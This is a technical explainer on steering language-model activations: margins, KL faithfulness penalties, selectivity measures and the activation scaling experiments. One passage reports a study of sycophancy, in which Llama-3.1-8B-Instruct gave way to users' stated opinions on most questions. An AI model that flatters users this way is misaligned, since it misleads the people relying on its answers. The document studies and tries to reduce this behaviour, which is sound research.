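To see this in the Warsaw example, let the final activation have two entries, h = (1, 3), and let the output vectors be (1, 0) for Warsaw, (0, 1) for London, (2, 0) for "the" and (0, 0) for "Poland". These give the original logits of 1, 3, 2 and 0. Here d = (1, −1) and g = 2. The table gives the shortest edit for each margin, with a tie at m = 0:

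| | Length of edit | Warsaw | London | "the" | "Poland" | Answer mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.73 |
| m = 0 | 1.41 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.21 |
| m = 2 | 2.83 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.05 |
| m = 10 | 8.49 | 7 | −3 | 14 | 0 | 0.0009 |

"The" becomes the top token even at m = 0, and its lead over Warsaw grows with the margin. A longer edit is gentler here. Adding (0, −2), which has length 2 instead of 1.41, also brings Warsaw and London level, at 1 each, and leaves "the" at 2.

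Most current models normalise the final activation before multiplying it by the output matrix, a step this algebra omits. They divide the activation by a measure of its size and rescale each entry by a learned weight, and some also subtract the mean and add learned constants. Without the subtraction or the constants, an edit can still flip the answer if d accounts for the learned weights, because dividing by a positive number cannot change which of two logits is larger. Margins are harder to obtain because the normalised vector has a fixed length before the learned weights are applied. The logit difference therefore approaches a ceiling as the edit grows, and no edit to the final activation can meet a margin above that ceiling. The division also rescales the logits of all the other tokens, including those whose output vectors are at right angles to d.

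### Choosing an edit by its margin, and choosing when to apply it

Two studies from 2026 use measured gaps between answers, one to choose the settings for an edit and the other to decide when to apply one.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* selected the combination of layer and signed strength that most increased the correct answer's score minus the score of the wrong answer suggested by the user. Because this difference is averaged without a cap, the rule can favour a setting that mostly widens the gap on questions where the correct answer already leads. The rule also ignores any damage on other tasks.

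The chosen setting only slightly reduced the share of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave way to simple statements of the user's opinion or doubt, from 57.4% to 55.0%. The reduction was larger when the user only expressed a wish for a particular answer, from 57.7% to 40.5%. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, dropped from 62.4% to 21.6%. With the same procedure, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's TriviaQA accuracy fell only from 39.6% to 36.2%. The researchers did not compare selection rules, so the vector itself may have caused Llama's loss of accuracy. Still, a rule that included accuracy on ordinary questions would probably have rejected the Llama setting.

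In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) intervene when the gap between a model's two highest next-token probabilities is small. They study models that answer questions about images and sometimes change their answer after a barely visible change in exposure or compression. Their edit shrinks the part of the activation associated with such changes. At each generated token, the model first runs without the edit to measure the gap. The edit switches on when the gap falls below 0.3, switches off when it rises above 0.7, and otherwise stays as it was.

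The rule came from comparing outputs on original and altered images. Of the 2,775 tokens where the predictions diverged, 93.0% had a difference below 0.3, against 11.7% of the 88,071 other tokens. But the other tokens are so much more common that they make up about 80% of those below the threshold. The gate therefore opens mostly at tokens where the predictions did not diverge, though it still edits far fewer tokens than an ungated method would. In six comparisons, gating raised the combined score for recovering changed answers and preserving stable ones by 1.5 to 9.0 points.

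This kind of gate suits answers where the top two tokens are nearly tied and a short edit is enough to change the answer. It is less well suited to confident errors. In the Warsaw example, "London" leads the next most probable token by about 0.41, so the gate would stay closed and the answer would remain wrong.

### When a larger margin is worth having

The best evidence that a margin can buy robustness comes from adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input so that a classifier gives a chosen wrong label. Carlini and Wagner minimise the size of the change plus a constant times

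f = max(Z(rival) − Z(t), −κ)

Here Z(t) is the logit of the chosen class, Z(rival) is the highest logit among the other classes, and κ is a confidence parameter. The function stops falling once the chosen class leads by κ. Adding κ to the function gives a one-sided hinge with m = κ.

With κ = 0 this amounts to the test for top-token success, which Edit A passes and Edit B fails. Carlini and Wagner also penalise the size of the change from the original input and look for the smallest weight on f that still gives a successful attack. Their hinge on logits succeeded in 100% of average cases, while a similar hinge on probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 74%, depending on how they kept the pixels within range.

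Carlini and Wagner set the margin κ to 0 for their main attacks. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tested larger values. For each κ, the researchers generated 9,000 altered images of handwritten digits against an undefended network, then tried them on a network protected by defensive distillation. Hardly any fooled the second network at low κ, but nearly 98% did at κ = 50 in the average case. Beyond 50 the success rate fell, because the attack had trouble reaching such large margins even on the first network.

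The extra margin helped because the two networks' decision boundaries are in different places. A margin can help steering in the same way. If rewording a prompt lowers the logit difference by at most 3, an edit with a margin above 3 on the original wording will still give the correct answer the higher logit on the new one.

But a margin gives no such protection when the edit's effect varies between inputs. Suppose an edit of strength β changes an item's logit difference from LD to LD + βs, where s is that item's response. Raising β to meet a larger margin helps items with a positive s but pushes items with a negative s further the wrong way. Among items that start out wrong, the flip rate cannot exceed the share with a positive s. Braun and colleagues found a negative s in about a third of all items. If the same proportion held among items that start out wrong, no strength would flip more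 than about two-thirds of them.

Training with a larger margin may find a direction that works on more inputs, or it may only lengthen the edit along the same direction. For a single answer pair at a linear final layer, once the edit points along d, the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors, a larger margin can only lengthen it, by 1/‖d‖ for each extra logit. At earlier layers, researchers can check which happened by rescaling the edits trained with small and large margins to the same length and comparing their flip rates on new prompts. If the large-margin edit no longer flips more answers, the larger margin only made the edit longer.

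## Faithfulness penalties and what they fail to catch

Lengthening an edit to gain margin also moves the logits of tokens outside the answer pair. Researchers who train edits can add a faithfulness penalty, a term that lowers an edit's score when the edit changes anything other than the choice between the two answers. The usual penalty does this only roughly, because it also penalizes the wanted flip and can be only slightly larger for a ruined prediction than for a clean one.

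### Three meanings of "faithful"

Stoehr and colleagues call an edit faithful if it leaves the probabilities of unrelated tokens largely unchanged. They adapted the term from research on circuits, which are small sets of components that researchers think produce a behaviour. A circuit is faithful if it still behaves like the full model when researchers zero out or corrupt everything outside it. An edit meant to flip an answer, however, has to change the output.

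"Faithful" can also describe an answer that follows its context. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, where they test a steering method on FaithEval, a set of questions with passages that contradict common knowledge. In this sense, the faithful reply to the Warsaw prompt is "London", the answer that steering is supposed to remove. They describe the test as one of both faithfulness and robustness against misleading information, but those two aims favour opposite answers on a prompt like the Warsaw one.

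### KL divergence and the penalty

Let p be the model's original next-token distribution and p′ the distribution after an edit. The KL divergence of p′ from p is

KL(p′‖p) = Σ p′(i) ln[p′(i) / p(i)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, with each token's change in log-probability weighted by its probability after the edit. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and the natural logarithm gives a result in nats. Swapping p′ and p changes the weights, so it usually gives a different value.

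Stoehr and colleagues measure the steered distribution against the original at both strengths:

F = −(1/N) Σ [KL(p′₊‖p) + KL(p′₋‖p)]

Here p′₊ and p′₋ are the distributions at strengths +1 and −1, and the outer sum is over N prompts. The best possible score is 0. In training, they multiply F by a weight and add the result to the effectiveness score from the hinge and a minimality term. They tried weights of 0, 1, 10 and 100.

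Their definition of faithfulness concerns unrelated tokens, but the KL divergence also covers the answer pair. It therefore penalizes even an edit that only swaps the probabilities of Warsaw and London.

### The least that a flip can cost

Stoehr and colleagues do not give a minimum for this penalty, but one follows from its definition by exponential tilting, which multiplies some probabilities by a factor and rescales the whole distribution to sum to 1. Suppose the wrong token w starts with a higher probability than the correct token c.

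1. Multiply p(c) by exp(t) and p(w) by exp(−t), leave the other probabilities alone, and divide everything by the new total Z. Call the result p\*.
2. The two answers tie when p(c) exp(t) = p(w) exp(−t). This makes t half the original gap in logits, and both products then equal √(p(c)p(w)).
3. The total is Z = 1 − p(c) − p(w) + 2√(p(c)p(w)), which simplifies to 1 − (√p(w) − √p(c))².
4. For any steered distribution p′, splitting the logarithm gives KL(p′‖p) = KL(p′‖p\*) + t[p′(c) − p′(w)] − ln Z.

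At a tie, the middle term of step 4 is zero. KL(p′‖p\*) cannot be negative, and it is zero only when p′ is p\*. The least cost of a tie is therefore

−ln[1 − (√p(w) − √p(c))²]

Putting the correct answer ahead makes the middle term positive, so a completed flip always costs more than this.

In the Warsaw example, the square roots are 0.802 and 0.295, and the minimum is 0.30 nats. The tie that reaches this minimum has logits of 2 for Warsaw, 2 for London, 2 for "the" and 0 for "Poland". Strength −1 has no corresponding minimum because the unedited model already gives London a higher logit than Warsaw.

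The minimum depends heavily on how confident the model was. It is 0.007 nats if the wrong and correct answers start with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, but 2.6 nats if they start at 0.99 and 0.001. A poor average faithfulness score may therefore mean only that the test set contains many confident errors. Researchers could correct for this by subtracting each item's minimum before averaging.

This penalty can also prevent the flip. With a margin of 0, the unedited model has a shortfall of 2 logits on the Warsaw item. At a penalty weight of 10, any edit that ties the answers incurs a penalty of at least 3.0, which is more than the shortfall it removes. The unedited model therefore scores better on the objective than every edit that flips this item. At a weight of 1, the smallest penalty for a tie is only 0.30, so that edit scores better than the unedited model.

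### Separating wanted from unwanted change

At strength +1, Edit A raises Warsaw's log-probability by 2 and lowers London's by 2, so its penalty is 0.644 × 2 − 0.087 × 2 = 1.11 nats. Edit B, which moves nearly all the probability to "the", has a penalty of 1.44 nats.

The gap is small because KL(p′‖p) depends on how probable the token that ends up with all the probability was at the start. If all the probability moves to token i, the KL is −ln p(i), where p(i) is that token's original probability. "The" started at 0.237, which gives 1.44. The same collapse onto "Poland", which started at 0.032, would have given 3.44.

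If every logit moved equally far in the opposite direction at strength −1, the penalty would rise by 0.27 nats for Edit A and 0.43 for Edit B, bringing the totals to 1.38 and 1.87. The penalty ranks the edits correctly, but a reader who saw only the totals would be unlikely to guess that one edit had destroyed the prediction.

The chain rule for KL divergence splits the cost into three parts. Let M and M′ be the answer mass before and after the edit:

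KL(p′‖p) = KL(mass) + M′ × KL(pair) + (1 − M′) × KL(others)

KL(mass) compares how probability is split between the answer pair and all other tokens. KL(pair) compares how probability is divided within the pair, and KL(others) does the same for the remaining tokens. The table gives each weighted term in nats, for both directions of the divergence.

| | Answer mass | Within the pair | Among other tokens | Total |
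|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A, KL(p′‖p) | 0 | 1.114 | 0 | 1.114 |
| Edit B, KL(p′‖p) | 1.313 | 0.00001 | 0.125 | 1.438 |
| Edit A, KL(p‖p′) | 0 | 1.114 | 0 | 1.114 |
| Edit B, KL(p‖p′) | 8.098 | 1.114 | 0.158 | 9.370 |

All of Edit A's penalty comes from the flip, and almost all of Edit B's comes from changes outside the pair. Adding only the answer-mass and other-token parts gives 0 for Edit A and 1.44 for Edit B in the usual order. This sum is closer to Stoehr and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, and an experimenter can compute it from the same two distributions.

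*SafeSteer* (2026), which trains a model's weights to refuse harmful requests, computes the KL divergence only over tokens related to safety, on the grounds that a loss over the whole vocabulary also affects tokens the model needs for its general abilities. A steering penalty would instead need to cover every token except the two answers. Simply dropping the answers from the sum is risky because a token that loses probability contributes a negative term, so the partial sum can fall below zero. Neither of the two parts from the chain rule can be negative.

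### Which way round to measure

KL(p′‖p) weights the within-pair divergence by M′, the answer mass after the edit, so an edit can reduce the penalty for a flip by taking probability away from both answers. Edit B reverses the preference within the pair just as Edit A does, but its penalty for the flip is 0.00001 nats instead of 1.114.

The discount also affects much milder edits. Suppose an edit must produce a logit difference of +2, and let k be KL(pair) for that change. Choosing M′ to minimise the total gives a cost of

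−ln(1 − M + M exp(−k))

In the Warsaw example, k is 1.52 and the minimum is 0.85 nats, less than Edit A's 1.11. The distribution that achieves this minimum has the best faithfulness score of any with that logit difference, but its answer mass is 0.37, down from 0.73. Its top token is "the", at 0.55, so choosing the most likely token would give the wrong word.

The penalty also does little to limit the margin. Deleting London and rescaling the remaining probabilities incurs a penalty of −ln(1 − p(w)), or 1.03 nats, and makes the logit difference infinite. An edit that could set every logit freely could reach any finite margin with a smaller penalty. After the deletion, "the" has a probability of 0.67 and Warsaw 0.24.

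KL(p‖p′) weights its three parts by the original distribution, so lowering the answer mass doesn't reduce the penalty. For a given logit difference, the edit with the smallest penalty leaves the answer mass and the probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. Edit A is that edit for a difference of +2. With the arguments in this order, edit B has a penalty of 9.37, and deleting London has an infinite penalty.

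The reversed order also misses some damage. Suppose an edit raises a nonsense token's probability from one in a billion to 0.1 and scales down all the others proportionally. KL(p‖p′) is only 0.11 nats, because the nonsense token has almost no weight in the original distribution, while KL(p′‖p) is 1.75 nats. Each order misses a kind of damage that the other detects, so it makes sense to report both.

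### Why the length of the edit is a poor substitute

A simpler way to limit an edit is to penalise its length. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that vectors of equal length can change the output by very different amounts. They add vectors to the final activation, aiming to raise a reward while keeping KL(p′‖p) low. If they could choose any output distribution, the ideal would be the original with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ), where λ is the weight on the KL term. The lowest-KL tie above has the same form, with a reward of +1 for the correct answer and −1 for the wrong one.

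Steering generally cannot reach this ideal, because adding a vector to the final activation changes all the logits at once, and only in combinations that the output matrix allows. In the earlier version of the Warsaw model, whose final activation had only two entries, no edit produces logits of 2, 2, 2 and 0. The smallest penalty for a tie in that model is about 0.39 nats instead of 0.30.

The same small model supports their objection to length. The shortest edit that ties Warsaw and London has a penalty of 0.74 nats, while the longer edit (0, −2) has a penalty of 0.42.

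In place of length, Entesari and colleagues use an approximation to the KL divergence that is accurate for small edits:

KL(p′‖p) ≈ ½ × variance of the logit changes

The variance uses the original probabilities as weights. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it incurs no penalty because its variance is zero. Steering with this penalty reached the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task.

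They warn that the approximation may fail for large edits, and Edit B is a very large one. Half its variance is 19.9, but the true value of KL(p′‖p) is 1.44. For Edit A, the figures are 0.84 and 1.11. The approximation still separates the two edits far better than the true KL does, because the variance grows with the square of the logit changes, while KL(p′‖p) levels off once one token has nearly all the probability.

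### Prompts and tokens outside the penalty

Stoehr and colleagues average their penalty over prompts from the task itself, so a good score doesn't show how the edit affects unrelated questions. That effect can be large, as with the sycophancy vector that cut Llama's TriviaQA accuracy by about two-thirds. Computing the same KL divergence on a sample of ordinary text would help detect such effects, and it would need no correction for intended answer flips because those prompts have none.

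The penalty also covers only the next token. As Entesari and colleagues set out, the total divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each position, measured on the text the steered model has produced so far. A changed first word alters the context for every later one. If the edit stays on while the model writes, small divergences can also add up. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer would accumulate 10 nats, but a test on the first token would measure only 0.05.

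### Completeness and selectivity

Another approach is to look for side effects in the activations. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The edit should change the number of the subject, "boy", from singular to plural without changing the number of the nearby noun, "keys", which has no bearing on the verb.

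To check both, they trained two small classifiers, called validation probes, to read the two properties from unedited activations. The probes' training data was separate from the data used to build the edits, and balanced so that neither property could predict the other. The scores use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

- completeness = 1 − distance between the subject probe's output after the edit and the intended value
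- selectivity = 1 − (distance between the other probe's outputs before and after) / (largest distance possible)
- reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose the second probe's probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The distance is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but if the model represents the subject's number clearly, the edit's completeness is close to zero, and so is its reliability.

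Canby and colleagues found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity in every method they tested. As they strengthened an edit, completeness rose until selectivity began to fall. In BERT's last layer, AlterRep, which pushes an activation across the boundary of a linear classifier, did best, scoring 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. FGSM, which takes a gradient step against a nonlinear classifier, scored 0.89 and 0.40. INLP, which tries to erase the property instead of reversing it, scored 0.33 and 0.78.

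FGSM and two related gradient methods did the most damage to BERT's verb choices at strengths beyond their most reliable settings. At those strengths, completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity was much lower. An experimenter who picked the strength with the most flips would therefore have picked one of those settings.

The ranking of methods is less settled than the trade-off. Canby and colleagues found in an earlier version of the paper that linear edits were more reliable in later layers and nonlinear edits were more reliable in other layers. In the version published in December 2025, they conclude that nonlinear edits are almost always more reliable.

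The probes were trained only on natural activations, so they may also be inaccurate on edited ones. Canby and colleagues suggest this is one reason methods that erase a property score low. Every subject noun in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so the probes' training data contained no examples of what those edits are meant to produce.

### HDMI's scores

Khorasani and colleagues used these measures to evaluate HDMI, their method of repeatedly raising the target's logit relative to the source's. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on subject–verb agreement in a corpus of natural sentences. PGD is a repeated version of FGSM.

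| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

HDMI's advantage over AlterRep comes entirely from selectivity. It did about as well with the much smaller Pythia-70m, where its reliability was 0.89.

The CausalGym results are more mixed. On one set of filler-gap sentences, where a word such as "what" stands for a phrase missing later in the sentence, HDMI had a completeness of 1.00 on Llama but a selectivity of only 0.47, giving a reliability of 0.63. FGSM and PGD had a selectivity of 1.00 and completeness above 0.9 on the same sentences. On Pythia-70m, HDMI scored 1.00 on both measures.

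Selectivity here covers only one nuisance property, chosen in advance. This is the grammatical number of a nearby noun for the agreement corpus, and the type of the most recent preposition for CausalGym, with a separate category for prompts that have none. On four of the CausalGym tasks, every method scored a selectivity of exactly 1.0000 on both models, probably because the prompts in those tasks hardly vary in their prepositions, so a probe would give the same reading whatever the edit did. If so, a perfect score is very weak evidence that an edit is clean.

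Khorasani and colleagues also scored the edited activation only with probes and did not evaluate the model's output. An edit could change the subject's number, preserve the preposition and still make an unrelated token the most probable next word. Since they edit the final layer by default, recording the answer mass would have taken very little extra computation.

A broader check avoids choosing a single nuisance property. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features of which only a few are active at a time. For each steered feature, Duan counted how many features in a later layer moved by more than 0.05, then divided that count by the size of the change in the logits.

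That division makes sense for comparing weak and strong features, but it can make a destructive edit look better than it is. Edit B's logit changes have a combined length of 11.9, compared with 2.8 for Edit A. If both edits disturbed the same number of features, Edit B would appear about four times as clean.

Duan also measured stability, or how consistently a feature pushes the logits in the same direction across contexts. In GPT-2 small, features that a statistical model had picked in advance as clean were more stable and disturbed fewer other features per unit of effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, they again disturbed fewer other features but were no more stable, so a good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

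### Protecting activations that are already right

An edit can also do harm by acting where nothing needs correcting. MAT-Steer, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, learns a separate vector for each of several attributes, such as truthfulness and lack of bias. For every token it also computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each attribute:

h′ = h + Σ G(h) v

The sum runs over the attributes, each with its own gate G and vector v. Training moves the activations from undesirable responses toward those from desirable ones, subject to three penalties:

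- the sum of G² over activations from desirable responses, which discourages edits where the attribute is already right
- the sum of G over activations from undesirable responses, which limits how many vectors act at once
- the squared cosines between pairs of vectors, which keep the attributes from interfering with each other

Finally, the method rescales each edited activation to its original length. Nguyen and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and measured Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

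| Version | Accuracy (%) | Change from full method |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.94 | |
| Without protection of desirable activations | 57.37 | −4.57 |
| Without the limit on active vectors | 58.08 | −3.86 |
| Without the penalty on similar directions | 59.69 | −2.25 |
| Without restoring the length | 59.88 | −2.06 |
| No edit | 49.91 | −12.03 |

Protecting desirable activations mattered most in this comparison. (Its contribution is given as 3.86 points in the paper's text, but in the results table that figure belongs to the limit on active vectors.) When each penalty is added alone to the basic training objective, the limit on active vectors helps more, adding 2.91 points compared with 1.66 for the protection. Both clearly help, but the results don't show which matters more.

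In a separate test, the gates worked roughly as intended. The toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on 100 toxic texts and 0.08 on 100 neutral ones, and the method edited an average of 3.9 tokens per toxic text and 0.6 per neutral text. It turned 86% of the toxic texts neutral.

This kind of protection helps keep an edit from breaking right answers, which KL on the flipped items cannot do. But the penalties apply to the gates and the angles between vectors, not to the vectors' lengths. Halving every gate and doubling every vector would leave the edit unchanged while cutting the protection penalty to a quarter. Restoring the activation's length afterwards limits its size but not how far its direction changes. Since none of the penalties uses the output probabilities, an edit could satisfy all of them and still lower the answer mass as Edit B does.

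## The activation scaling experiments: flips, faithfulness and sparse edits

Stoehr and colleagues released their activation scaling study in October 2024, a month before it appeared in conference proceedings. They combined the two-sided hinge and the KL penalty with a third term that keeps an edit sparse. They then asked whether an edit can work just by strengthening or weakening parts of a model, or whether it must push activations in new directions. They used the country-capital and indirect object tasks on models that were small even for 2024, GPT-2 and Pythia models of at most 1.5 billion parameters.

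### The minimality term and the combined objective

By their definition, an edit is minimal if it changes activations in only a small number of locations. A location is one layer, one token position and one site, such as the output of the attention block. Gradient training can't use a count of changed locations directly, because the count jumps as soon as a parameter leaves zero and is flat everywhere else. Stoehr and colleagues therefore penalise the sum of the absolute values of the edit's parameters, known as the L1 norm:

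M = −Σ |θ(j)|

The L1 norm pulls a parameter toward zero equally hard however small it is, so parameters that have little effect tend to end up at or near zero. A penalty on squares would pull less strongly as the parameter shrank and leave many small values. After training, the researchers count only the parameters with an absolute value above 0.01.

The full training objective is

Ψ = E(m) + λ(F) × F + λ(M) × M

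Here E(m) is the hinge score at margin m, F is the KL penalty, and the two λs are weights. Each of the three terms is at most zero, and training maximizes Ψ. With λ(M) = 1 and no change in the KL penalty, keeping a scalar of 0.5 raises Ψ only if it reduces the average shortfall by more than half a logit.

The penalty and the count both apply to parameters, although minimality is defined in terms of locations. This biases both measures against vector edits. In GPT-2 XL, a vector edit at one location can count as 1,600 changes, while a scalar edit at 900 locations counts as at most 900. To copy a scalar edit, a vector edit has to add αh, so its penalty is |α| times the sum of the absolute entries of h. If those 1,600 absolute values averaged 0.5, the vector version's penalty would be 800 times as large. Penalising the sum of the vectors' lengths across locations would fit the definition better.

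### Scalars, vectors and dynamic scalars

The table compares the three edits on one site of GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers and a prompt of 19 tokens.

| Edit | Change to the activation | What training learns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation scalars | h′ = h(1 + βα) | one number per layer and position | 912 |
| Steering vectors | h′ = h + βv | one vector per layer and position | 1,459,200 |
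| Dynamic scalars | h′ = h(1 + βα), with α = g·h/‖h‖ | one vector g per layer | 76,800 |

The effect of multiplying an activation by a scalar depends on the site. Scaling a block's output makes that one update larger or smaller. Scaling the residual stream has a less direct effect, because GPT-2 and Pythia normalise the stream before each block reads it, which cancels any positive scalar. The scaling only changes the size of the stream relative to what later layers add to it. If the stream at some position is made 1.5 times as long, those additions count for a third less relative to it. After the last layer nothing more is added, so a positive scalar on the stream doesn't change the logits.

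One of the study's maps shows the learned scalars for a GPT-2 XL example where the correct name was Tom. They enlarged the residual stream at "Tom" around layers 15 to 20 and shrank it at "Anne". Stoehr and colleagues read this as promoting the correct answer. That may be right, but given the normalisation, the enlargement could also work by reducing the relative effect of later updates on the stream at "Tom".

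Plain scalars and vectors belong to fixed token positions, so a new prompt must have as many tokens as the training prompts, and ideally the same structure. Dynamic scalars remove this restriction. All positions in a layer share one vector g, and the scalar α is the dot product of g and the activation rescaled to length 1. With g = (0.5, 0), an activation of (3, 4) has length 5 and gets α = 0.3, so at β = 1 it grows to (3.9, 5.2). An activation of (−3, 4) gets α = −0.3 and shrinks to (−2.1, 2.8). With the same g, the method can therefore identify the relevant token anywhere in the prompt.

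### The grid and its Pareto fronts

For the main comparison, Stoehr and colleagues edited the attention and feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 small at every layer and position. They tried values of 0, 1, 10 and 100 for each of the two weights and the margin, which makes 64 combinations for each kind of edit.

The three aims compete, so no single combination is best. A result is on the Pareto front if no other result is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose three edits score (−1, −5), (−3, −2) and (−3, −6) on effectiveness and faithfulness. The first two are on the front. The third is not, because the first is better on both measures.

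In the trade-off between effectiveness and faithfulness, about half the points on the front were scalar edits and half were vector edits. So on these tasks, scalar edits seem to have lost fairly little by being unable to change direction. In the trade-off between effectiveness and minimality, scalars made up about 85% of the front. Much of that lead comes from how minimality is counted, since a vector edit in GPT-2 small has 768 entries per location and a scalar edit has one. The 85% is good evidence that scalar edits use fewer parameters, but weaker evidence that they change fewer places in the model.

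A share of the front is also a poor measure of quality, because ten nearly identical settings take up more of it than one far better setting. One end of each front is trivial too. The unedited model has perfect faithfulness and minimality, so an edit that does almost nothing can be on the front without flipping any answers.

Vectors were generally more effective than scalars on the training prompts, but their effectiveness dropped more on the test prompts. Edits that were more effective in training also tended to be less faithful in testing. Stoehr and colleagues take both results as signs of overfitting, which is plausible with so many parameters. But the link with faithfulness may have a simpler cause. A large margin and weak penalties produce strong edits, which should flip more answers and disturb more tokens on any prompts, including the training prompts. Comparing each edit's faithfulness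 on training and test prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

They drew the fronts from test scores, so some settings may be on them by luck. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured how well such choices hold up, using ordinary steering vectors for seven behaviours in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour and direction, Raj picked the strength with the largest gain among those whose estimated loss on three general benchmarks stayed within a budget, then tested that strength on new questions. The behavioural gains carried over well (rank correlation 0.945), but with a budget of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen edits both kept their gain and stayed within the budget. This share rose to 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points.

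The strictest budget may make the problem look worse than it is. Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the budget, and with 1,172 to 1,500 questions per benchmark, a harmless edit can fail by chance. Even so, a point on a front needs a second test on fresh data before anyone relies on it.

### Generalisation to a new template

Stoehr and colleagues also trained all three edits on country-capital prompts, using the same settings for each. They scored each edit on the training prompts, on test prompts with the same wording, and on prompts of the same length with different wording. The scores measure effectiveness at a margin of 0, and a score of 0 is perfect.

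| Edit | Training prompts | Test prompts | New template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation scalars | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Dynamic scalars | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

Scalars did badly here even on the prompts they were trained on, so generalisation was not their main problem. On the test prompts, their average shortfall was 13 times that of the vectors. This fits poorly with the even split on the Pareto front. The table covers only one group of settings, which may have suited vectors better, while the front covers the whole grid. Still, I would be cautious about calling the two equally effective on this task.

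The vectors show little sign of overfitting to particular countries, since their shortfall was only 0.06 logits larger on test prompts than on training prompts. Changing the template increased the shortfall far more, by 2.04 logits for the vectors, 1.80 for the dynamic scalars and 1.09 for the plain scalars.

The last column compares all three edits on the same prompts, so it can be used to rank them. Plain scalars came last by about half a logit. The difference of 0.06 between dynamic scalars and vectors is too small to mean much without error bars. The column has no score for the unedited model, so it can't show whether any of the edits worked. If the original gaps on the new template averaged less than 2.1 logits, all three edits did worse than no edit. This can happen because an edit that pushes an item the wrong way adds to its shortfall.

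Stoehr and colleagues nevertheless describe the vectors' generalisation as strong, and find it surprising because the vectors are tied to positions and the words at those positions had moved. They suspect that most of the steering happens at the last token, where the model gathers what it needs for its prediction. In Pythia-1.4b, scalars trained for attention heads at that position alone were highly effective. The heads with the largest scalars included the one that Yu and colleagues had rescaled to change the model's answers on the same task, though some heads in earlier layers also stood out. Scoring the trained vectors on the new template, with the edits switched off everywhere except the last token, would directly test whether most of the steering happens there.

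Dynamic scalars were also tested on prompts of varying length from several tasks. Training and testing on the same task gave the best results, but one set trained on a mix of tasks came fairly close.

### Different vectors from the same prompt

When Stoehr and colleagues fitted steering vectors to the same prompt five times in GPT-2 XL, the vectors pointed in different directions each time. Their lengths were more consistent, so the largest changes were at roughly the same locations in each run.

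The training objective makes this likely. A single prompt sets only two conditions, one for strength +1 and one for strength −1, and training can adjust about 1.5 million numbers in the edit to meet them. Every edit that meets both margins gets the same effectiveness score. The other two terms in the objective narrow the choice, but the edit that training finds can still depend on the random noise it starts from.

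*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a more general reason. A small edit v changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of slopes of the logits with respect to the activation. If J sends a nonzero vector u to zero, then v and v + u have the same effect, so we can't tell from the outputs which is the "real" direction. The argument holds only if such a u exists, at least approximately, and the edit is small enough for the slopes to stay accurate.

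In their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, adding a random vector at right angles to v changed the measured strength of five traits, such as politeness, by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. They also built two vectors for each trait, each by a different method. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the resulting trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

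These results are weaker than they look because two edits that both do very little will also have nearly equal effects. The pair with a cosine of −0.54 makes this a real possibility, since vectors pointing in largely opposite directions should normally push a trait in opposite directions. Comparing each pair with the unsteered model would show whether the edits have much effect.

### Borrowed scores as scalars

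Researchers often score a model's components by their effect on the logit difference, without training an edit. Stoehr and colleagues used scores from three such methods as the scalars α, adjusting only the overall strength β. For one country-capital prompt in GPT-2 small, scores from activation patching and from a faster gradient-based approximation both flipped the answer. The same scores also worked on a prompt about a different country. Scores from direct logit attribution, which measures how far each activation points toward the output vectors of the answer tokens, did not work on either prompt and were on a much larger scale.

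This demonstration uses only two prompts and doesn't compare methods, but it suggests that a flip on such a simple task doesn't require a trained edit. Training still has the advantage of fixing the scale, so strengths of +1 and −1 have a definite meaning.

### Limits and later work

Stoehr and colleagues name the small models and the small, synthetic tasks as limitations. They expect computing power to be the only obstacle to using larger models. They warn that the results depend strongly on many settings, including the learning rate, the number of epochs and the starting noise. The learning rate can affect even the minimality count. Adam, the training algorithm they used, usually moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step. At the rates they typically chose for single prompts, a scalar could pass the 0.01 threshold after about 10 steps, but a vector entry would need about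 100.

No direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026, but later studies have tested parts of the idea on larger models, with mixed results for scalars.

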